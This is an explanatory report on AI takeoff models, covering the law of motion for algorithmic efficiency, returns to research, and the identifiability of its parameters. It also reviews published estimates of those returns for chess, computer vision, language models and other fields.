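# Identifiability of AI takeoff model parameters from data gathered before AI research is automated

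## What do takeoff models predict, and which unknown quantities decide the answer?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Takeoff models are sets of equations, most of them borrowed from the economics of growth, used to estimate how long this period would last and how much AI would improve during it. Many start from full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI without human researchers. The most discussed outcome is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Modellers hold chips fixed because new factories and data centers take years to build, whereas a developer can deploy better software almost at once.

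In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion might not follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the number of AI researchers, or some scarce input may hold back the whole process.

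Forecasters who accept that AI will take over AI research still disagree widely about the result. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran a model that could accommodate thousands of forecasts, and the explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

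### The law of motion

Most of the recent models share one equation. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves. Let R stand for research effort, the combined input from human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute (computing power spent on research trials, as opposed to final training runs or serving users). Then, leaving out a constant that only sets the units,

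dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much that speed increases when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because parallel researchers duplicate work and get in one another's way.

The role of β (beta) is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns speed into a growth rate:

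growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

When β is positive, constant research effort produces ever slower proportional growth in efficiency, because researchers find the easy improvements first. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort rises.

The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe whole economies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains how Jones reconciled it with steady growth: ideas get harder to find, but better technology has also supported a larger population, and so more researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that fits this account, from research on computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken far more research labor over time.

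*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applied this kind of growth theory to AI, and in 2023 Davidson built an early formal model of takeoff around compute. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999, had reached a similar point using a different approach. They wrote equations in which faster chips speed up the machine researchers who design the next chips.

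### What changes when AI supplies the research

Jones's economy needs a growing population to keep going. After full automation, software takes over that part. If an AI researcher needs half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many of them. In the simplest case research effort is then proportional to efficiency, R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

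dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A,

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates; if they are below 1, progress slows down. When research effort grows at a steady exponential rate, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Daniel Eth and Davidson work through a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers, later four, and so on. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

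| Case | Papers needed for the first, second and third doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. In the accelerating case, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into eight months. The equation must stop describing reality before those eight months end.

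The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly that change happens. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−λ). For example, r is 1.25 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.8 and when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Progress becomes ten times faster after about seven times the length of the first doubling in the first case, and after about thirteen times that length in the second. A forecaster who knew r exactly would still be uncertain about the timing by a factor of two in this example. The direction is also uncertain, because published ranges for r lie on both sides of 1.

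It is also unclear what A should measure, because, as Tadepalli points out, the level of technology has no natural units. If one analyst tracked A and another tracked its square, the second would estimate a β half as large from the same history. The threshold of 1 is therefore correct only on a scale where AI labor grows in proportion to A. The compute needed to run a model comes closest to such a scale, since it determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. But Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r for AI use the compute needed to train a model.

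Counting copies also leaves out their quality. Ord suggests that the standard model describes an "efficiency explosion" and gives something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that, on the standard account, enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires both the efficiency of AI researchers and the share of research tasks they can perform to increase fast enough.

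### What could stop the acceleration

r determines whether progress accelerates at first. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) largely determines how soon progress stalls, and the efficiency ceiling determines how far it can go.

So far R has been a single quantity. In practice an AI researcher with an idea needs computing power to test it. Economists commonly combine two such inputs, here research labor L and experiment compute C, as follows:

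R = [a · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of labor. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes L^a · C^(1−a), and extra labor always helps, though by less and less. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

For its simulations, Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, so research labor grows 900-fold. If a = 0.5, labor and compute start out equal, and compute stays fixed, research effort rises 30-fold at σ = 1 but does not quite double at σ = 0.5. In the second case, no amount of extra labor would take it past double. Aghion and colleagues drew the same lesson for whole economies, where essential things that are hard to improve may limit growth however good we become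 at everything else.

Acceleration now requires r · s to be greater than 1, where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when labor alone rises by 1%. When σ = 1, s stays equal to a. When σ is below 1, s shrinks towards zero as AI labor outgrows compute, so acceleration must eventually end, however large r is. This assumes that the compute available for experiments is fixed, but researchers dispute whether more efficient software would allow more experiments on the same compute. Forethought's simulations set σ = 1, which rules out a hard bottleneck by assumption.

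The efficiency ceiling is the highest algorithmic efficiency that any software could reach on given hardware. The law of motion contains no such limit, so modellers have to add one. Forethought does it by letting the returns to research fall by an equal amount with every doubling:

r after n doublings = r₀ · (1 − n/N)

Here r₀ is the value of r at full automation, and N is the number of doublings between that point and the ceiling. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, well before software reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling were 30 doublings away, a factor of about a billion, and r₀ were 2, progress would speed up for 15 doublings. If r₀ were 1.2, it would speed up for only five doublings, a 32-fold gain, and then slow down. Davidson and Houlden concede that this model of the decline is very specific and could err in either direction.

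Forethought's results also depend on how much progress speeds up on the day AI takes over AI research, which Davidson and Houlden put between 2-fold and 32-fold. Chan and colleagues point to possible limits on progress, namely shortages of data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. Ord shows that if such processes set a minimum time for each round of improvement, progress can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date. Ord also objects to the habit of writing the feedback as a power of A, since other plausible formulas give milder explosive growth.

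### Two ways for data to fall short

Estimating r, σ and the ceiling is a problem of identifiability. Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström set out the idea in a 1970 paper, and it is now common in biology, where modellers often have many unknown rates and few measurements. *Think before you fit* (2025) formally defines a model as identifiable when different parameter values always lead to different probability distributions for the data. If two sets of values lead to the same distribution, researchers cannot tell from any observation which set is correct.

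Suppose a customer buys one coffee and one croissant every morning and records the total. After a thousand mornings, the customer knows the sum of the two prices but still cannot tell what the coffee costs. The coffee's price is not structurally identifiable from these totals, meaning that even perfect and unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. If the customer bought a second coffee one morning, the increase in the total would be its price.

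Now suppose the order does vary, but the customer has only three totals, all half-remembered. The customer could work out the prices in principle, but the estimates would be too rough to be useful. A parameter is practically identifiable if the noisy and limited data actually available fix it closely enough. How close is enough depends partly on the purpose, and *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability still lacks a universally accepted mathematical definition.

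According to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), more informative data can resolve practical unidentifiability, but structural unidentifiability persists until someone changes the measurements or the model. Longer and cleaner records of AI companies' growth would therefore be worth buying if σ is only practically unidentifiable. If σ is structurally unidentifiable from such records, the money would be better spent on an experiment, such as giving a research team more staff but no more compute.

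### What counts as data from before automation

Pre-automation data means any data gathered before AI systems can do all of AI research, including data from today, when they do part of it. Cunningham and colleagues have compiled much of the public data.

| Kind of data | Example | Mainly informs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of staff | Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025 | r |
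| Growth of compute | The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year | r and σ |
| Growth of efficiency | Estimates run from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining (the first stage of training) to tenfold a year for the whole process | r |
| Firms' spending | About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments | r and σ |
| Experiments | Proposed: teams that receive randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute | σ |
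| Effects of partial automation | Technical workers in one survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive | How far AI labor can stand in for human labor |

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and none of the entries directly measures the efficiency ceiling.

Using such records to predict takeoff also requires assuming that r stays the same when AI does the research, which cannot be confirmed from the records themselves. Forethought argues that r can be studied now because research by AI is a special case of research in general. Cunningham and colleagues make the assumption explicit by combining human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, R, which acts on existing knowledge in the same way whatever its makeup. This is a reasonable starting point, but it could fail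 if AI researchers are much better at some kinds of discovery than at others. The growth equations also may not hold at the far faster growth of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues observe that economists have tested them mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

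## Why does a record of steady growth reveal a ratio of parameters but not the parameters themselves?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency over the past decade are roughly consistent with steady exponential growth, and AI companies' staff and computing power have also grown exponentially. A forecaster can calculate r, the returns to research, from such a record by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But the record contains no information about λ and β separately, and the speed of a takeoff depends on both.

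### What steady growth determines

With its constant restored as θ (theta), the law of motion gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_A = ln θ + λ · ln R − β · ln A

The logarithm of any quantity changes over time at that quantity's growth rate. If g_R is the growth rate of research effort, differentiating gives

d ln g_A/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

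The left side shows whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Growing effort pushes it up by λ · g_R, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas pulls it down by β · g_A. Under balanced growth, when effort and efficiency each grow at a constant rate, the left side is zero. The two terms on the right must then be equal, so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Suppose research effort grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.86 a year, the rate that Tadepalli uses for staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. Effort then grows 2.4-fold each year, doubling every 9.7 months. If efficiency doubles every 8.1 months over the same period, r is 1.2.

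For any value of λ, setting β to λ/1.2 and adjusting θ reproduces exactly the same efficiency at every date. A longer record of steady growth would therefore make the estimate of r more precise but leave λ as uncertain as before.

Even the estimate of r depends on the period the analyst chooses. Cunningham and colleagues note that the formula is exact only under balanced growth, and approximately right when g_A is nearly constant. Tadepalli adds that if the number of human researchers and the stock of compute were fixed, balanced growth would be possible only if r = 1. The analyst therefore needs a historical period in which companies kept hiring. It also helps if AI did little of the research in that period, because the analyst can then use growth in staff as a measure of growth in research effort.

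Technology has no natural units, which creates a separate ambiguity. In Tadepalli's model, a 1% rise in the general level of technology raises AI efficiency by η% (eta). Changing the scale used to measure technology multiplies η and β by the same factor but leaves λη/β unchanged, so Tadepalli estimates only that combination. Research effort has the same problem, since replacing R with its square would halve λ. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by adopting the convention that doubling every input doubles R. Conventions like these give λ and β definite values, but finding those values still requires data in which growth is not steady.

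### One history, two futures

Two pairs of values show how much a steady record can hide.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.12, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Doubling time of efficiency when effort grows at 0.86 a year | 8.1 months | 8.1 months |
| Immediate speed-up if research effort suddenly rises 100-fold | 16-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Gain in efficiency needed for the growth rate to double after full automation | about 1,000-fold | about 10^15-fold |

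If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, progress would at first be 100^0.6 (about 16) times as fast if λ were 0.6, and 100^0.12 (about 1.7) times as fast if λ were 0.12. At those speeds, a year's worth of progress would take about three weeks in the first case and about seven months in the second.

The last row follows from the equation for full automation, in which the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The exponent is 0.1 for one pair and 0.02 for the other. With an exponent of 0.02, the growth rate doubles only after A has grown by a factor of about 10^15, which may well exceed the efficiency ceiling, in which case the growth rate would never double. Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the related point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r mainly governs the long run and that the short run may be more complicated. A forecaster who has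 established only that r is 1.2 therefore cannot say whether automation would transform the pace of AI progress or barely change it.

### What a break in the trend would add

Research effort has to depart from its trend before λ can be separated from β. Suppose effort had been growing at 0.43 a year and its growth rate then doubled to 0.86. With r at 1.2, the doubling time of efficiency would eventually fall from 16.1 months to 8.1 months. The value of λ would affect how long this fall took, but not the final doubling time.

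The equation for d ln g_A/dt can be rewritten in terms of 1/g_A, which is proportional to the doubling time:

d(1/g_A)/dt = β − λ · g_R · (1/g_A)

The gap between the current doubling time and its new long-run value therefore shrinks at the rate λ · g_R. About 63% of the gap closes in 1/(λ · g_R) years, which is 1.9 years if λ is 0.6 and 9.7 years if λ is 0.12. One year after the break, efficiency would be doubling every 12.9 months if λ is 0.6 and every 15.3 months if λ is 0.12. After five years, it would be doubling every 8.7 and 12.9 months, respectively.

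A break also makes the simple formula for r misleading. Immediately after the switch, effort grows twice as fast but efficiency still grows at its old rate, so g_A/g_R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Two years later, the ratio would be back up to only 0.89 if λ were 0.6, and 0.66 if λ were 0.12. An analyst who kept dividing growth rates would conclude that r was below 1 and that a software intelligence explosion would fizzle, even though r had not changed. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the returns to research away from balanced growth as future work.

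Noise makes the adjustment hard to see. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Even with data from 231 models over more than a decade, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Telling 12.9 months from 15.3 with a single year of data would require far better measurement. Separating λ from β depends on changes in the growth rate, which are harder to measure than the growth rate itself.

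### What statistical methods can recover

Growth in real records is never perfectly steady, and every irregularity acts as a small break. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho survey four ways to estimate the law of motion from such records.

Dividing the growth rates is the simplest method and needs only two averages. It works well under balanced growth, or when effort rises throughout the period and λ is large. Otherwise it can be very inaccurate. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, it gives an r of 2.4, about three times the result of a more careful method.

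Linear regression fits the logarithmic equation directly, using the levels of effort and efficiency to explain the growth rate. The analyst must divide the record into intervals short enough that effort is nearly constant in each. Efficiency must also rise in every interval, because a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use regression on the US data.

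When growth is nearly steady, a regression has trouble separating λ from β. If ln A and ln R rise together in a straight line, many combinations of the two parameters fit equally well. If the correlation between the two series is ρ (rho), the effective number of observations for telling λ and β apart is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². For US productivity and the number of researchers, ρ is about 0.974, so the 67 annual observations from 1948 to 2014 are worth only about three. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

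Maximum likelihood estimation adds random variation to the law of motion and searches for the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. It can handle declines and sudden leaps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. But the analyst must specify how the random variation works, for example whether it is independent for each researcher or shared by all researchers working at the same time. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

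The method did separate λ from β for Stockfish. The measure of effort was the number of tests that Stockfish's developers run each day, which their testing system records. This number was much less closely correlated with efficiency than the number of researchers was with US productivity. The record was also long, with about 255 measurements of efficiency. In principle, estimating the three unknowns λ, β and θ requires growth rates from at least three periods, and allowing for even simple noise requires a fourth.

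Most of AI has no record like this. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, studies of fields such as computer vision report only an average rate of progress over several years. For these fields, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad probability distribution for each parameter and shifts weight towards the values that fit the data. This works even with fewer observations than unknowns, and here it amounted to updating on a single data point. For computer vision, the resulting 90% interval spans a factor of about three for r but about twenty for λ, as expected when the data fix only a ratio. With a single data point, it is also impossible to check whether the law of motion fits at all.

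### Has AI investment already broken from its trend?

Staff growth shows no obvious break. In 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, and that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 since the start of the year. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to reach 8,000, which would continue roughly the same trend.

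On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's staff grows 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, but these counts are too rough to reveal a modest change. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* notes that market research firms often report more employees than the press reports Epoch AI relies on. The notes to Epoch AI's *AI companies* database warn that staff counts are not always comparable, partly because many OpenAI employees work in support roles that Google may not count as AI staff.

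Spending on compute is growing quickly, as it was before. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's annual compute spending grew after November 2022 at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold annually. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, updated in November 2026, reports fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending. The two figures are for different companies, and they are too close to suggest that the growth rate has changed.

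The most dramatic change is in the use of AI to do research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference", meaning running AI models that write code for its staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. This looks like the kind of break that could separate λ from β, although its effect on total research effort may have been small.

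Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of R by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. OpenAI has not published the share of its research spending that goes to coding inference, but suppose it rose from 0.1% to 10% over the six months. Under this formula, that would increase research effort by only about 10%, because the share was tiny for most of the rise. At a growth rate of 0.86 a year, effort rises by more than 50% in six months anyway. The true effect of coding inference could be larger, since the weights are correct only if the company divides its budget efficiently, and a company may take time to adjust to a tool that is improving so fast.

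The data on efficiency are also weakest for the period when a break is most likely to have happened. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the compute used to train models released since 2024 are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill think that algorithmic progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One acceleration is weak evidence about λ because it could come from extra effort or from one lucky discovery, like the neural network in Stockfish.

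### Research effort responds to expected progress

A clear break in well-measured data would not by itself show what caused it. All the methods above work best if effort changes for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. In practice, companies hire and invest when they expect progress, a problem economists call endogeneity.

In the law of motion, θ represents how productive research is at a given level of effort and efficiency. Suppose a new idea raises θ and companies respond by doubling their staff. Progress speeds up partly because of the idea, but a regression attributes the whole change to the extra staff and overestimates λ. If companies instead hire more people to keep progress going when ideas run short, effort rises as θ falls, and the regression underestimates λ. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for Stockfish could be wrong in either direction for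 this reason.

The ratio r is not safe either. If θ itself grows at a rate g_θ, balanced growth requires g_θ + λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore

g_A/g_R = λ/β + g_θ/(β · g_R)

The second term on the right is an error in the estimate of r. If θ grows by 0.1 a year and effort by 0.86, the error is 0.23 when β is 0.5, but 1.16 when β is 0.1. So an analyst who does not know β cannot tell how much a small upward drift in θ would distort the estimate. Such a drift is quite plausible, because contributions from other fields raise θ if the analyst counts only the effort of language-model researchers. For example, Ho and Whitfill point out that language models commonly use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision.

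AI progress also funds further research, because better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more researchers and chips. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold during 2024, 4.7-fold during 2025, and then at a rate of 7.5-fold a year up to August 2026. If research effort did break from its trend in these years, one of the causes was probably the same progress that research effort is supposed to explain.

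Economists usually deal with endogeneity by looking for an instrument, something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues could not find one that had enough data and was more believable than the assumption that effort is independent of how promising the research is. Instruments also tend to make estimates noisier, which is a serious problem when the record is short.

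An earthquake that closed a chip factory would reduce experiment compute, and so the amount of research, for reasons unrelated to AI. But it might also change the kind of ideas that researchers pursued. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have favored algorithms that work best in large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a lasting shortage, developers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. An analyst could not then attribute the whole change in progress to the lost compute.

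## What do existing estimates of the returns to research show?

Published central estimates of r for software run from about 0.8 to 3.5, and most of the ranges around them include 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates after full automation. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted as efficiency and as research effort.

| Field | Source | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
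|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
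| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – |
| AI software | Eth and Davidson for Forethought | Several | – | 1–4 |
| AI software | Davidson and Houlden for Forethought | Researchers in computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

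The ranges are of different kinds. The range for chess is a 95% confidence interval that Tadepalli calculated from the published standard error. The other ranges for Erdil and colleagues and for Ho and Whitfill cover the middle 90% of the probability, while Forethought's researchers set theirs by judgment. Only the ranges for SAT solvers and for Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimate for language models are entirely above 1.

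The ten rows also overlap, so they contain much less evidence than ten separate studies would. Both Forethought reports draw on the computer vision estimate by Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to the same field.

### Chess and other software

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how much each new version gains in Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into efficiency by treating about 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of computing speed. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. An r below 1 is evidence against an explosion, but this estimate doesn't rule one out because 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

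Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the misleading ratio of 2.4. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% in the long run. In the fitted model, the rest of the growth is effectively temporary and comes from gains that were still easy early in the project and from the jump in 2020. If AI research is also in an easy early phase, estimates made by dividing growth rates will also be too high.

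Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives more weight to chess than to the other fields because of the chess data. Another advantage of chess is that the data cover the compute needed to run a program, the kind of efficiency that matters most for a takeoff on fixed hardware. The computer vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, and the one for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, concerns how much experience they need. But Stockfish is a single chess program with one narrow goal, so we may learn little from its returns about research on general AI.

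In the data Erdil and colleagues used for the other four fields, efficiency doubled every 9 months in computer vision and every 11 months in reinforcement learning. It doubled every two years in SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, and every 6.3 years in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The researchers measured effort by counting the authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, who had published on each subject.

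The estimate for SAT solvers is the highest in the table, but it is fragile. Its doubling time comes from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The simple ratio of growth rates for this field is 4.2, which implies that the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year. If effort had actually grown by 12% a year, the ratio would be 2.9.

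The estimates of the separate exponents also look doubtful. In computer vision, the median estimate of λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Duplicated work should keep λ below 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the problem but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the two exponents that make it up.

Returns in other fields vary too much to offer much guidance. Epoch AI puts r at about 0.25 for the US economy, close to an earlier estimate of 0.32 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, cite estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though they suspect both are somewhat too high.

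### Forethought's adjustments

Eth and Davidson reached their range of 1 to 4 by combining the estimates for software with a rougher one for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, giving an r of about 4. They also argued that the other estimates leave out new capabilities and better post-training (fine-tuning and other improvements made after a model's first stage of training), two sources of progress that might each double r. They lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where compute is held fixed.

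Davidson and Houlden instead started from a single number, the r of 1.4 for computer vision, and adjusted it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers smarter | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
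| Improvements get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting value only because large guesses in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first adjustment doubles r, and without it the other steps would end at about 0.6, well below the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden then set the bounds of their range a factor of three below and above 1.2, at 0.4 and 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate therefore follows from a central guess and a chosen width. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but the resulting probability should not count as a measurement.

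### Two estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways, with one result above 1 and the other below. When they measured effort by the number of papers on both natural language processing and deep learning, the central value was 1.89, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning.

In the second, they used OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. The growth of effort is again an average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending:

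r = g_A / (w · g_C + (1 − w) · g_L)

Here g_A, g_C and g_L are the growth rates of efficiency, compute and staff, and w is the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill set g_A to 1.1, which corresponds to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. They set g_C to 1.3, the growth rate of OpenAI's annual spending, and g_L to 0.85.

The weight comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, including their shares in the company, and using a broader definition of research raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 0.67:

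r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The exact weight matters little, since values from 0.59 to 0.75 give an r between 0.99 and 0.93. Leaving out compute matters more, since r would be 1.29 with staff as the only input. The estimate of 0.96 also doesn't account for compute staying fixed during a software intelligence explosion. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest case, correcting for this cuts r by about two-thirds.

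The gap between 1.89 and 0.96 comes more from how effort was measured than from language models themselves. If efficiency grew at 1.1 a year in both cases, an r of 1.89 would imply that effort grew at about 0.58 a year, half the rate at OpenAI. Neither measure covers all the research that improved language models.

### What the measures of effort leave out

Paper counts miss much of the work inside AI companies, which often publish nothing about the models they train. Paper counts also don't directly measure experiment compute. Company research and experiment compute have probably both grown faster than the number of papers, so an analyst who uses paper counts to measure research effort will underestimate its growth and overestimate r. A large increase in minor papers would have the opposite effect, because the count would rise faster than useful research.

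Estimates of r also depend on how broadly a field is defined. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of effort, such as the number of people working on the leading chess programs, often grows much faster than a broad one, such as the number working on all game-playing programs, because it starts from a lower base. Choosing the narrow measure therefore gives a lower r. Comparing how well the measures fit the data may not settle the choice, because Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort explains progress better than assuming that effort has no effect.

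The estimate based on OpenAI counts only OpenAI's own research effort, but its researchers also use ideas from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, total effort has grown more slowly than OpenAI's, and the true r is above 0.96. For example, if outside research supplied half of the total effort and grew at 0.4 a year, total effort would have grown at about 0.78 a year, and r would be 1.4.

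The bias would be in the opposite direction if outside contributions had grown faster than OpenAI's own effort. It would be small if outside ideas rarely work at the scale of the largest models, a possibility that Ho and Whitfill raise.

Spending is an imperfect measure even of a company's own inputs. If salaries rise, doubling spending less than doubles research effort, so counting dollars overestimates the growth of effort and underestimates r. With compute the error may go the other way, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. If computation per dollar grew at 0.3 a year, OpenAI's compute would have grown at 1.6 instead of 1.3, and the estimate of r would fall from 0.96 to 0.81.

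### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates of efficiency gains differ even in a field as well studied as computer vision. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 9 months, while OpenAI found a halving time of 16 months. OpenAI looked at a fixed level of performance, which Davidson and Houlden consider closer to a takeoff with fixed hardware. With the same growth in researchers, Epoch AI's rate gives an r of 1.4 and OpenAI's gives 0.8.

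Estimates vary more for language models. A 2026 review by Epoch AI collects estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given performance is falling, and their central values range from threefold to about twentyfold a year. The review's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Researchers obtain such figures in two main ways. Some choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it over time, and fit a line through the compute each one needed. This often leaves only a few models to fit. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison to a full year implies that compute efficiency grows more than 200 million-fold.

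Others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. This uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. One influential study, which found threefold annual progress, assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

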